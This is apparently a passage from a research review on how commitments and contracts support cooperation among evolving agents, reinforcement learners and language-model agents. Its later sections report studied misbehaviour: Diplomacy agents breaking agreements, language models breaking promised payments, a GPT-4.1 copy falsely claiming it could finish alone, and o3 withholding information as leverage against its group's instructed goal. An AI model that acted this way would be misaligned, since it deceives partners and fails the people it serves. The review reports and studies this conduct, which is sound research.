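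In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) found a similar conflict in models without prior agreements. When individuals could give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators, punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced higher welfare. They also modelled an institution whose punishments reduced defectors' payoffs by three times what it spent. Welfare was highest when about 80% of individuals cooperated, and harsher punishments raised cooperation further but lowered welfare. According to *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), few studies have systematically compared institutions by their effect on welfare.

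All these results also depend on whom people meet and copy. The models of agreements let everyone meet everyone else, but real people mostly deal with neighbours and acquaintances. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying rule to language models and found that population size can matter too.

A capacity for commitment can also spread because it helps people take from others. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* contrasts games of trust, where commitment can make both sides better off, with the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder committed to refusing low offers can get a larger share, but the sum stays the same. The paper argues that even commitments that harm the common good can evolve, and that this may help explain the human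 taste for revenge.

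## Contracts among agents trained by reinforcement learning

An agent trained by reinforcement learning changes its behaviour by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards, whereas the imitators in evolutionary models copy whole strategies from one another. Researchers have given such learning agents several kinds of commitment, but they studied agreements between programs before they studied programs that learn to make them.

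### Agreements between programs before learning

Reid Smith's contract net (1980) is a way of sharing work among computers. A computer with a task to hand out announces it, others send bids, and the first awards the contract to whichever seems best suited. The winner can split the task and announce the parts. These are contracts only in a loose sense, because the computers have no interests of their own and so no reason to lie in a bid or abandon a task. Sandholm and Lesser's leveled commitment contracts came out of later work on self-interested agents.

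Munindar Singh formalized commitments between programs. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and a result that the debtor will bring about if the condition holds. If Ben promises Ana his pump in return for her motor, he is the debtor, and his commitment becomes unconditional when the motor arrives. He discharges it by delivering the pump. Ana can release him or assign her claim to Carla, and Ben can delegate the delivery to another supplier. An outsider can check whether Ben has kept his commitment without inspecting his program, because all of this concerns public events, but recording a commitment doesn't give a self-interested program a reason to keep it.

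### Why separate learners end up defecting

Suppose Ana and Ben are now learning programs that give with probabilities *p* and *q*. In the exchange of motor and pump, Ana's average payoff is 5*q* − 2*p*. She controls only *p*, and raising it lowers her payoff whatever *q* is. If she keeps adjusting *p* in the direction that increases her reward, it falls to 0. Ben's *q* falls to 0 for the same reason. Both would gain if *p* and *q* rose together, but neither program can learn this by varying only its own behaviour.

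*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three players. Each picks one of two actions, and a player who picks differently from the other two wins 1. If all three pick the same action, they get 1/3 each. Suppose Carla always picks A. If Ben also picks A, Ana gets 1 by picking B and 1/3 by picking A. If Ben picks B, Ana gets nothing either way. The same is true for Ben, so both learn to pick B, and Carla wins every time. Ana and Ben could have averaged 3/8 each by independently picking A three-quarters of the time.

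The same thing can happen in richer environments. In Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard, apples grow back faster when more are left in the patch, and an empty patch never recovers. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained increasingly large groups of agents there in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the orchard. Each agent keeps the whole apple it picks but bears only a share of the lost regrowth, a share that shrinks as the group grows.

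Self-interested learners can still come to cooperate. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which they do, provided they value the future enough relative to the immediate temptation to defect. Hughes and colleagues found that a learner became cooperative when they paired it with a program that copied its actions. Their learners could respond to reciprocity but didn't develop it among themselves.

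### One agent proposes, and the others can veto

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let learning agents sign contracts before they play. They work with Markov games, in which the agents' actions affect their immediate rewards and the state they face next. A contract specifies transfers of reward between the agents, depending on the state and their actions. The transfers always add up to zero. One agent proposes a contract, and each of the others can veto it. If nobody does, the environment enforces the transfers. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

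In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, the contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5. The table shows how this changes typical payoffs for that game, with Ana's listed first.

| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only Ana cooperates | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only Ben cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

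Under the contract, if Ben cooperates, Ana gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. She therefore does better by cooperating whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. Any transfer above 1 would have this effect. Unlike a fine paid to an outsider, the transfer also compensates a player who cooperates when the other defects.

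Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if every agent can observe the whole state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. This is a stronger kind of result than a folk theorem because it rules out inefficient equilibria.

The exchange of motor and pump shows how the argument works. If Ben vetoes Ana's contract, they both withhold and get 0, so he won't accept less than 0. The highest possible total is 6, so Ana can't get more than 6, but she can get as close to it as she likes. For example, her contract could make anyone who withholds pay the other 10, and also make Ben pay her 2.99. The penalty is large enough that both give, whatever they expect of each other. Ben accepts because he gets 0.01, which is more than the 0 he would get by vetoing.

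If an equilibrium had a total of only 5, Ben would have to get at least 0, so Ana would get at most 5 and could do better by proposing the contract just described. The same argument rules out any equilibrium with a total below 6. In a longer game, the contract penalises any departure from the best joint plan in each state, and each agent with a veto must get at least what it would have got without a contract.

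Ana keeps the whole surplus because Ben's only alternative is the original game. In equilibrium he accepts a proposal that gives him exactly 0. If he accepted only proposals that gave him more than 0, Ana could always gain by halving the amount she offered, so she would have no best proposal. The theorem therefore guarantees efficiency but not fairness, since an agent's share depends heavily on who proposes.

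This is consistent with Jackson and Wilkie's result that offers of side payments can lead to inefficiency, because in their model both players make promises at once and neither needs the other's consent. In the contribution game, each player's solo payoff was 3, but mutual contribution yields only 4 in total. If only Ana can propose, Ben can't change her offer, and vetoing it leaves them both with 0. She can therefore take almost all of the 4, so she has no reason to settle for 3.

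Christoffersen and colleagues show by example that the theorem fails with several proposers. If nothing takes effect unless their contracts match, for instance, Ana and Ben may each demand the whole surplus, and neither can then gain by changing their demand alone. Someone has to decide who proposes, or how to choose among proposals. (In *CoopEval* (2026), a test of language-model agents, every agent proposes a contract and the group picks one by vote.)

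### Learning to use contracts

The theorem describes agents that already know the best joint plan and can predict one another's replies. Learning agents have to learn how to act under a contract and which contracts are worth signing. If they learn both at once, they judge contracts while still acting almost at random. A good contract then looks worthless, so they learn to reject it and never get the practice that would reveal its value.

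Christoffersen and colleagues address this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the training program imposes randomly drawn contracts, and the agents learn how to act under each. In the second, they keep that behaviour fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. The method borrows from research on training one agent to pursue many different objectives, since each contract in effect gives the agents new rewards.

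The experiments included three environments that unfold over many steps:

- Harvest is an orchard like the one described above. Contracts charge an agent for picking apples where few are left.
- In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Contracts reward agents for cleaning, at the others' expense.
- In the merging task, cars and an ambulance approach a point where the road narrows, and delay is far more costly for the ambulance. Contracts pay the cars for letting it through.

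Contracts generally raised total reward above what separately trained selfish agents achieved. But MOCA did worse than a baseline in the two-agent version of Harvest and in a simpler public goods game. The existence of an efficient equilibrium evidently doesn't guarantee that learners will reach it, or that contracts will outperform other training methods.

The designers also chose which behaviour would trigger a payment, and the agents learned only how large the payment should be. A designer who knows to charge for apples picked from a sparse patch must already understand the dilemma. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) later showed that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare even if agents see only part of the state, but richer sets are also harder to explore. Language models offer one way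 around this because they can draft their own contracts, as they do in the experiments in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026).

An outsider can also search for a good contract. Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this in Cleanup, starting with five agents that harvest apples. The outsider could recruit up to five cleaners and tax the harvesters to pay them. Testing each contract requires training a whole group of agents, so the search uses earlier results to decide which contract to try next. It tried only 20 contracts in each of five runs.

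The best contract recruited all five cleaners and set the tax at just 0.04. Each harvester's return rose from 30.27 without recruitment to 49.96, while each cleaner got 0.28. The rules required only that cleaners get at least 0, so, like Ben, they ended up barely better off than if they had refused.

### Committing to actions

Agents can also bind themselves to actions directly. Hughes and colleagues tested this in a game where three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must give one of their own chips to another player or discard it. The player who ends with the most chips wins a reward of 1, which is split if players tie. Two players who give chips to each other would get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing, but each would rather receive chips than give them. Separately trained agents learned to discard all their chips, so all three tied.

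The experimenters then let each agent name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two agents named the same deal, the environment blocked every other action. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two consistently shared the win. When all three could, they competed to be in the winning pair. The payoffs add up to 1, so every gain from a contract came at the expense of the player left out.

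In another version, agents who had signed a contract had six time steps to carry out the promised action, and lost 1 unit of reward if they didn't. This made learning harder, because agents that act at random break most of their contracts and soon learn not to sign any. Hughes and colleagues therefore forced agents to offer randomly chosen contracts some of the time during training. The agents first signed agreements to discard, and later discovered agreements to give. They gave less than under the stricter system, probably because partners sometimes broke their contracts.

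*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* extends action commitments to whole groups. At every step, each agent proposes an action and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan, which binds them only if everyone commits. This protects each agent from being the only one to cooperate, but without payments it can't help when the best plan leaves someone worse off. In Geffner and colleagues' A-or-B game, both playing B gives Ana 10 and Ben −3, while both playing A gives each of them 0. Ben would refuse to commit to B, but he would accept a contract that also paid him 4.

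Binding actions is also cumbersome in long games, because agents may need a new agreement at every step.

### Gifts and shares of reward

Some researchers have given agents an extra action that transfers reward to another agent. In a single exchange, an uncommitted gift gives Ben no reason to hand over his pump. If Ana pays him beforehand, he keeps the money whatever he does, and once he has handed over the pump, she has no reason to pay. A selfish learner in her position learns to stop giving. Gifts can help more when agents meet repeatedly or only need to coordinate. Jiachen Yang and colleagues (2020) trained agents to choose gifts by predicting how these would change what others learned, so that an agent can benefit from giving when the gift improves its partner's later behaviour.

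Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose that agents commit in advance to sharing a fixed proportion of whatever they earn. This takes one agreement, and nobody has to specify which actions count as cooperation. Suppose Ana and Ben each keep a share *s* of their own payoff and hand over the rest. By giving her part, Ana lowers her own payoff by 2 and raises Ben's by 5, so giving is better for her if

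5(1 − *s*) > 2*s*, or equivalently *s* < 5/7.

The agents can each keep up to about 71% of their rewards and still want to cooperate. Willis and colleagues call this threshold the game's self-interest level. The lower it is, the more of their rewards the agents have to share to make cooperation worthwhile.

With more than two agents, how much each must share can depend on who receives it. In one of the paper's examples, three players sit in a circle, and each can give up 1 to provide 3 to the next player. If they divide what they share equally between the other two, each can keep at most 60% of their rewards for cooperation to be in everyone's interest. If each shares only with the player whose help they need, they can keep 75%. When each player's cooperation benefits the other two equally, redirecting the shares doesn't raise the 60% limit.

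In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues took agents that had already learned to be selfish and gradually increased how much of their rewards they shared. In one seven-agent environment, the average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. Further sharing brought no improvement. At 29%, an agent still counts its own reward two and a half times as heavily as any one of the others'. But it also gives away most of its reward, so an agent that expects to earn more than the others may not want to sign the contract.

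### Mediators that learn

Agents can also delegate to a mediator, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's work. A good plan for the mediator is hard to work out in a complicated environment, so *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trains the mediator alongside the agents. The mediator is trained to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegate to it.

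Adding a mediator was enough to produce cooperation in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Without one, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With one, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate only when both agents had delegated.

With three players, free-riding returns. In one of the paper's games, a player who contributes gives up 1, and each contribution gives every player 2/3. If all contribute, they get 1 each. But if Carla stays out, a mediator that maximises Ana and Ben's total will still contribute for them, because this gives them 1/3 each instead of nothing. Carla then gets 4/3, so she prefers to stay out.

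Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints to the mediator's training. Agents who delegate should do at least as well as they would by leaving, and agents who stay out should do no better than they would by joining. In this game, the mediator can satisfy both constraints by contributing for Ana and Ben only 75% of the time when Carla stays out. Carla then averages a reward of 1, the same as if she joined. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. The table gives average reward as a share of the maximum.

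| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 65% | 89% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 25 | 0% | 1% | 82% |

The five neighbours discussed earlier couldn't make a threat like this, because once someone had stayed home, the others did better by going ahead. Ana and Ben would also rather have the mediator contribute every time, since holding back lowers their average payoff from 1/3 to 1/4. The threat works because they have handed the decision to the mediator. This requires a mediator that everyone trusts. These games are also simple enough that the best joint behaviour is obvious.

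In longer games, agents can delegate for several steps at a time. The mediator then has to make delegation worthwhile only on average over that period, so it can have an agent make a sacrifice at one step and compensate it at another. Ivanov and colleagues found that longer periods gave the mediator more power to raise total reward. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how the gains are divided and trains a mediator that tracks each agent's returns separately.

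### Agreements that agents can break

In most of these systems, the environment makes it impossible to break an agreement. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens without that guarantee in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need one another's support to win battles, but the rules don't oblige them to keep their promises.

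Kramár and colleagues took agents that had learned to play without communicating and added a procedure for negotiating. An agent simulates the next turn under various deals, then looks for one that would benefit both sides, using the Nash bargaining solution to balance their gains. When agreements were binding, agents whose deals fixed each side's exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. Agents that only promised not to attack had an advantage of at most 56%.

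When agreements weren't binding, agents that broke them whenever it seemed useful won two to three times as often as those that always kept them. This advantage shrank greatly against agents that stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. Other agents went further and spent the rest of the game trying to lower the cheat's chance of winning as well as to raise their own. When these sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won significantly more often than the cheats.

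Kramár and colleagues tuned a more sophisticated cheating agent to play against six sanctioning agents, adjusting how much it had to gain, and how weak its opponents had to be, before it would break an agreement. The most successful version kept at least 99.7% of its agreements. With promises not to attack, it typically waited until about turn 82 to cheat, in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it cheated. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. The threat of retaliation deters less when little of the game is left, as in a repeated exchange with a known end.

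The sanctions aren't fully self-sustaining either. An agent that attacks a cheat reduces its own chance of winning, so it may learn to leave the punishing to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one, and suggested that repeated games against the same opponents might strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Their agents' playing skills also stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show whether agents that learned to play and negotiate together would become more or less honest.

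## Contracts among language-model agents

Unlike the reinforcement learners, language-model agents can propose contracts in plain words and argue about the terms without special training. According to Wyse and colleagues, Peyman Shahidi and fellow economists speculated in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could greatly lower the cost of making agreements. One of the conditions of the Coase theorem would then hold much more often than it does between people. But easier contracting is useful only if the agents choose good terms and act sensibly after signing.

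In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of contracts among agents based on GPT-4. They wrote a contract for each game, and the agents decided how much a player who broke its terms would pay the others. Contracts raised the total payoff from 20 to 60 in a prisoner's dilemma and from 60 to 84 in a public goods game. In 80% of the public goods runs, every agent contributed the maximum. In one run, an agent kept its money and rejected the contracts, and the others began to copy it. In the orchard game Harvest, contracts raised the total by a third and made the apples last 18 rounds instead of 13.

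The Harvest agents did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and how long the contract would last. Yan and colleagues concluded that simpler contracts worked better for the models of the time. They ran each version of a game only five or ten times, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### A board game in which agents write the terms

In CT-Bench, which Wyse and colleagues adapted from the bargaining game Colored Trails, the agents negotiate most of the terms themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and want to reach the opposite corner. Entering a square uses one chip of that square's colour. The start and goal are green, and the other squares are seven red and seven blue. Ana has 14 red chips and 2 green, while Ben has 14 blue and 2 green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20, plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player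 who doesn't scores 0. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who reaches the goal using six chips in total scores 70.

There are 80 boards. On 20 "independent" boards, both players can finish using only their own chips. On 20 "mutually dependent" boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On 40 "asymmetric" boards, Ana can finish alone but Ben needs at least one of her chips.

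In the main version of the game, players can only promise to pay for some of each other's moves. They can't hand chips over, and they are free to refuse to pay when the time comes. Suppose both players on a mutually dependent board can take a six-move route, and each promises to pay for two of the other's moves. If both keep their promises, each spends four chips on their own moves and two on the other's, and scores 70. But if Ben lets Ana pay for his moves and then refuses to pay for hers, he scores 80 and she scores 0. As in the exchange of motor and pump, he gains by breaking his promise, but here his gain is small compared with her loss.

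Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate for up to eight turns before anyone moved:

- In a coded trading contract, the players agree who will pay for which squares. Another language model, acting as a judge, turns the agreement into a structured record, and both players must approve it. The game then makes the payments automatically. A player who has run out of the chips they promised scores 0.
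- In a natural-language trading contract, the players negotiate over the same things, but nobody writes a summary. The judge rereads the whole conversation at each turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- In a points contract, the players promise each other up to 20 of the points they will get for finishing.

Six models played: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, and a large and a small version of Qwen3. Their prompts included an instruction to care only about their own scores. The prompts also included the best route for each player, so that the models could concentrate on bargaining.

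### Coded contracts and contracts in words

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded trading contract and 46% with a natural-language one. The points contract made little difference. Across all boards, both players finished in 62% of games with it and 60% without a contract.

Surprisingly, enforced contracts in natural language did worse than no contract. Wyse and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on contracts that were not enough to get them to the goal. The terms don't explain the result, since natural-language and coded trading contracts covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player. Each player needed help with two squares, so they usually had to make further deals during the game. With natural-language contracts they proposed only 1.4 such deals per game, compared with 3.0 under coded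 contracts, and accepted half as many. When a model declined to trade, it cited its existing contract 94% of the time if the contract was in natural language and 74% of the time if it was coded.

A bad judge could also have caused the drop, but Wyse and colleagues found only 3 mistakes among 1,155 moves the judge had approved. That check would miss moves the judge wrongly rejected. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, agreements in plain language helped even when nobody enforced them, so plain language alone doesn't seem to be the problem. But their agents didn't have to notice that the agreement was too short and then bargain for the rest.

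Whether a contract helped also depended on how well the models kept their promises without one. Haiku missed 1% of the payments it had promised, Llama Maverick 13%, GPT-4.1 23%, the large Qwen 39%, Llama Scout 53% and the small Qwen 94%. The table gives the average score per player on the mutually dependent boards for three of these models, each playing against a copy of itself.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract (all boards) | No contract | Coded trading contract | Natural-language contract |
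|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 70.0 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 60.9 | 63.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3 (small) | 94% | 5.8 | 50.0 | 42.5 |

Haiku already got the highest possible joint score without a contract, so a contract could only lower it. The small Qwen, the least reliable model, improved greatly with either kind of contract, even though the average score across models fell under natural-language contracts.

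GPT-4.1 also played against the other two. Without a contract, the small Qwen kept only 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1 when it moved first. Qwen scored 51.5 on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. A coded contract raised GPT-4.1's average to 48.5 and Qwen's to 65.2. Qwen benefited from being unable to cheat, much as Ben benefits from a fine for keeping his pump. But when GPT-4.1 played Haiku, which kept every promise, the coded contract lowered GPT-4.1's average score by about 10 points and Haiku's by about 1.

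Contracts were much less useful in another version of the game, where players could swap chips on the spot and didn't have to rely on promises. On mutually dependent boards, the models got 93% of the highest possible joint score without any contract, but only 64% with natural-language contracts, again because they traded less.

### When one player can manage alone

Ana has an outside option on the asymmetric boards because she can score 70 without Ben if her chips cover a six-move route. Giving up a chip for one of Ben's moves would lower her score by 5, so she should ask for something in return. For example, she could take a different route with two blue squares and have Ben supply the chips for both. If Ben needed only one of her chips, she would then score 75 and he would score 65 instead of 0.

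The models seldom found deals like this. Without a contract, they never both did better than they could have alone, and with coded contracts they managed it on only 6% of the asymmetric boards. The coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Almost half of these contracts gave each player the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that models fall back on an even split because the stronger player has to work out a new route and a matching contract at the same time, which is hard.

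Points are easier to bargain over, and the stronger players used their advantage more. In one published negotiation, a copy of GPT-4.1 that could finish alone demanded 20 points for its help. It settled for 18 and promised nothing in return, although the other player had pointed out that it needed only one chip. In points contracts, copies of GPT-4.1 in the stronger position secured 12.9 points more than they gave up when each player could see the other's position, chips and best route, and 5.1 more when they couldn't. Speaking first also seems to help, since the player who opened the negotiation got about 60% of the promised points even on boards where neither player had an advantage.

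The models also made mistakes about their own positions. In another published negotiation, neither player could finish the board alone, but one copy of GPT-4.1 claimed that it could. The other copy accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer.

The results come from a small game in which two players meet once, and all six models date from 2025. Each model played only against itself, apart from the pairings with GPT-4.1. Each played one game per board under each type of contract, except GPT-4.1, which played five. For GPT-4.1, the share of natural-language games in which both players finished differed by 10 percentage points between the single run and the five runs, but the contracts ranked the same. The order of the three main results on mutually dependent boards is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

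### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* tests contracts against repeated play, reputation and mediation. Its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small Qwen3 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. Except under reputation, where partners changed at random every round, the models played in every possible combination. There were four social dilemmas:

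- an ordinary prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players, in which giving up 1 provides 0.5 to each player, including the giver;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price gets 2 more than it, and the other gets 2 less than it;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides, without seeing this choice, whether to share the returns.

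To set up a contract or a mediator, each agent wrote a proposal, and the agents then voted for every proposal they approved of. They then decided whether to accept the winning contract, which set side payments, or whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

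| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often. When the mechanisms were available, the models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs and what they expected the others to do. They seem to have cooperated because the mechanisms made cooperation in their own interest.

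Reputation did poorly partly because several models often defected from the start. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all but the Gemini models defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, and models defected 80% to 100% of the time against anyone who had defected in the previous round. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

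Contracts could also make individual players much better or worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. The small Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets if everyone contributes. Both averages varied a lot between runs, but they show that payments can make a member's result very different from the group's.

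### What the theorem leaves open

The experiments accompany a theorem about what rational players could achieve. If every player strictly prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, contracts and mediators can each produce that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can too if the chance of another round is high enough, though reputation also requires players to know enough about one another's past.

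Suppose that in the exchange of motor and pump, Ana and Ben both propose a contract under which anyone who gives their part collects 3 from the other. If both give, the payments cancel out and each ends up with 3. As with the fine of 3, giving is best for each whatever the other does. Both vote for this contract and accept it, because they plan to withhold under any other arrangement.

But there is also an equilibrium in which Ana and Ben reject every contract and withhold. A contract takes effect only if both accept it, so if Ben is going to reject it, Ana gets 0 whether she accepts or not and has no reason to change her plan. The same is true for Ben. This equilibrium is subgame perfect. It would disappear if only Ana could propose and Ben could only veto, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' design, because Ben's decision alone would then determine whether the contract takes effect.

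Mutual rejection seems a fragile prediction, because accepting a good contract can never hurt Ana and might help her. The models usually accepted. In most of the games, at least one proposal had every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players accepted the winning contract even more often.

### Bad proposals and unequal skill

The theorem does not establish whether agents can write a suitable contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, which was harder, Claude's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, but the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time. The two players in that game have different roles and temptations, so a contract that treats them identically may not work.

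A group needs only one good proposal, if its members recognise it. This may be why contracts did better than mediators at first. Once the group had chosen a contract, the models could easily work out what to do. With mediators, GPT-4o and the small Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning proposal made delegation worthwhile. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

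Contracts helped less in a stag hunt, where players need only assurance and the best outcome pays each player 5. The average payoff was 3.7 without a mechanism and 4.3 with contracts, compared with 4.7 with mediators and 4.8 with repetition. GPT-4o and the small Qwen each averaged 3.5 with contracts, the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for them. Writing and judging a set of payments may have been harder for these models than playing the stag hunt.

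Selection then removed most of the differences between mechanisms. The simulation started with equal numbers of each model and ran for 1,000 steps. Weak models became rarer, as did models that had done well only by exploiting generous partners. In the public goods game with contracts, the small Qwen model fell from the second-highest payoff at the start to the second-lowest at the end.

This is encouraging if people choose among existing agents according to how much they earn. But the simulation changed only how common the six models were, so we can't infer from it whether agents trained under these mechanisms would go on cooperating or learn to write contracts that exploit others. The high final scores also suggest that contracts have no lasting advantage over repeated play among capable models. Repeated play doesn't require a court, and contracts are more useful for agents who won't meet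 again or whose partners vary in skill.

### Failing to help when helping is free

Contracts work by changing incentives, but agents may fail to help one another for other reasons. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied this in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each worked on two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for any piece, and whoever sent it kept a copy. Every agent was prompted to maximise the group's total revenue. With perfect play, the group could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

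To find out why groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system made all the requests, and the agents had to answer them. In the other, the system answered all the requests, and the agents had to ask for what they needed. The agents had to submit finished tasks in both conditions. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a share of the number completed under perfect play.

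| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for what it needed. OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly once it no longer had to decide whether to share. 39% of o3's recorded private thoughts were about withholding information or using it as leverage, and the model called one piece of data "a great bargaining chip". Nobody had told o3 to bargain, and it gained nothing by withholding information.

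The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Automating the requests should have made its work easier, but its output fell from 50% to 17%. When agents made their own requests, o3-mini sent about 95% as many replies as it received requests, and it rarely wrote about withholding. The automated system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of requests.

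Yadav and colleagues then paid agents a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information they sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, while GPT-4.1 mini's rose only from 12 to 14. A contract under which agents paid each other for help would probably have similar effects, although the agents would have to fund the payments themselves. It might greatly increase the output of an agent that treats information as something to trade, but do little for one that can't organise its own work.

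The two kinds of failure are hard to separate completely. Explicitly telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks doubled GPT-5 mini's output. The bonus helped less, even though sharing had appeared to be the model's main weakness. The CT-Bench players had a similar mix of problems. Some broke their promises, and others signed contracts that couldn't get them to the goal.

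### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, in more realistic settings. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinator serve everyone. The agents could talk to one another but could not sign binding contracts. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a budget for running AI models overnight that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents shared a limited number of machines for testing code before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a clinic that was already full.

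For the first two settings, the table gives the value achieved as a share of the best possible plan's value. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to make way got a new one.

| Setting | Model | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Shared budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code testing | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
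| Code testing | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

Some of the remedies involved no bargaining. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what other callers said raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's rate. For the shared budget, adding a leader told to rank jobs by value helped groups of every size, and groups with a leader and four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

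In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but it could see that message only 47% to 67% of the time when it placed the order.

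Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule in the ordering system that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read all its messages. Opus 5 groups then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the rule. Allowing only a leader to check out made almost no difference. The message-reading rule worked like a commitment device because it removed the option of ordering too early, but it didn't require the agents to negotiate it or even agree to it.

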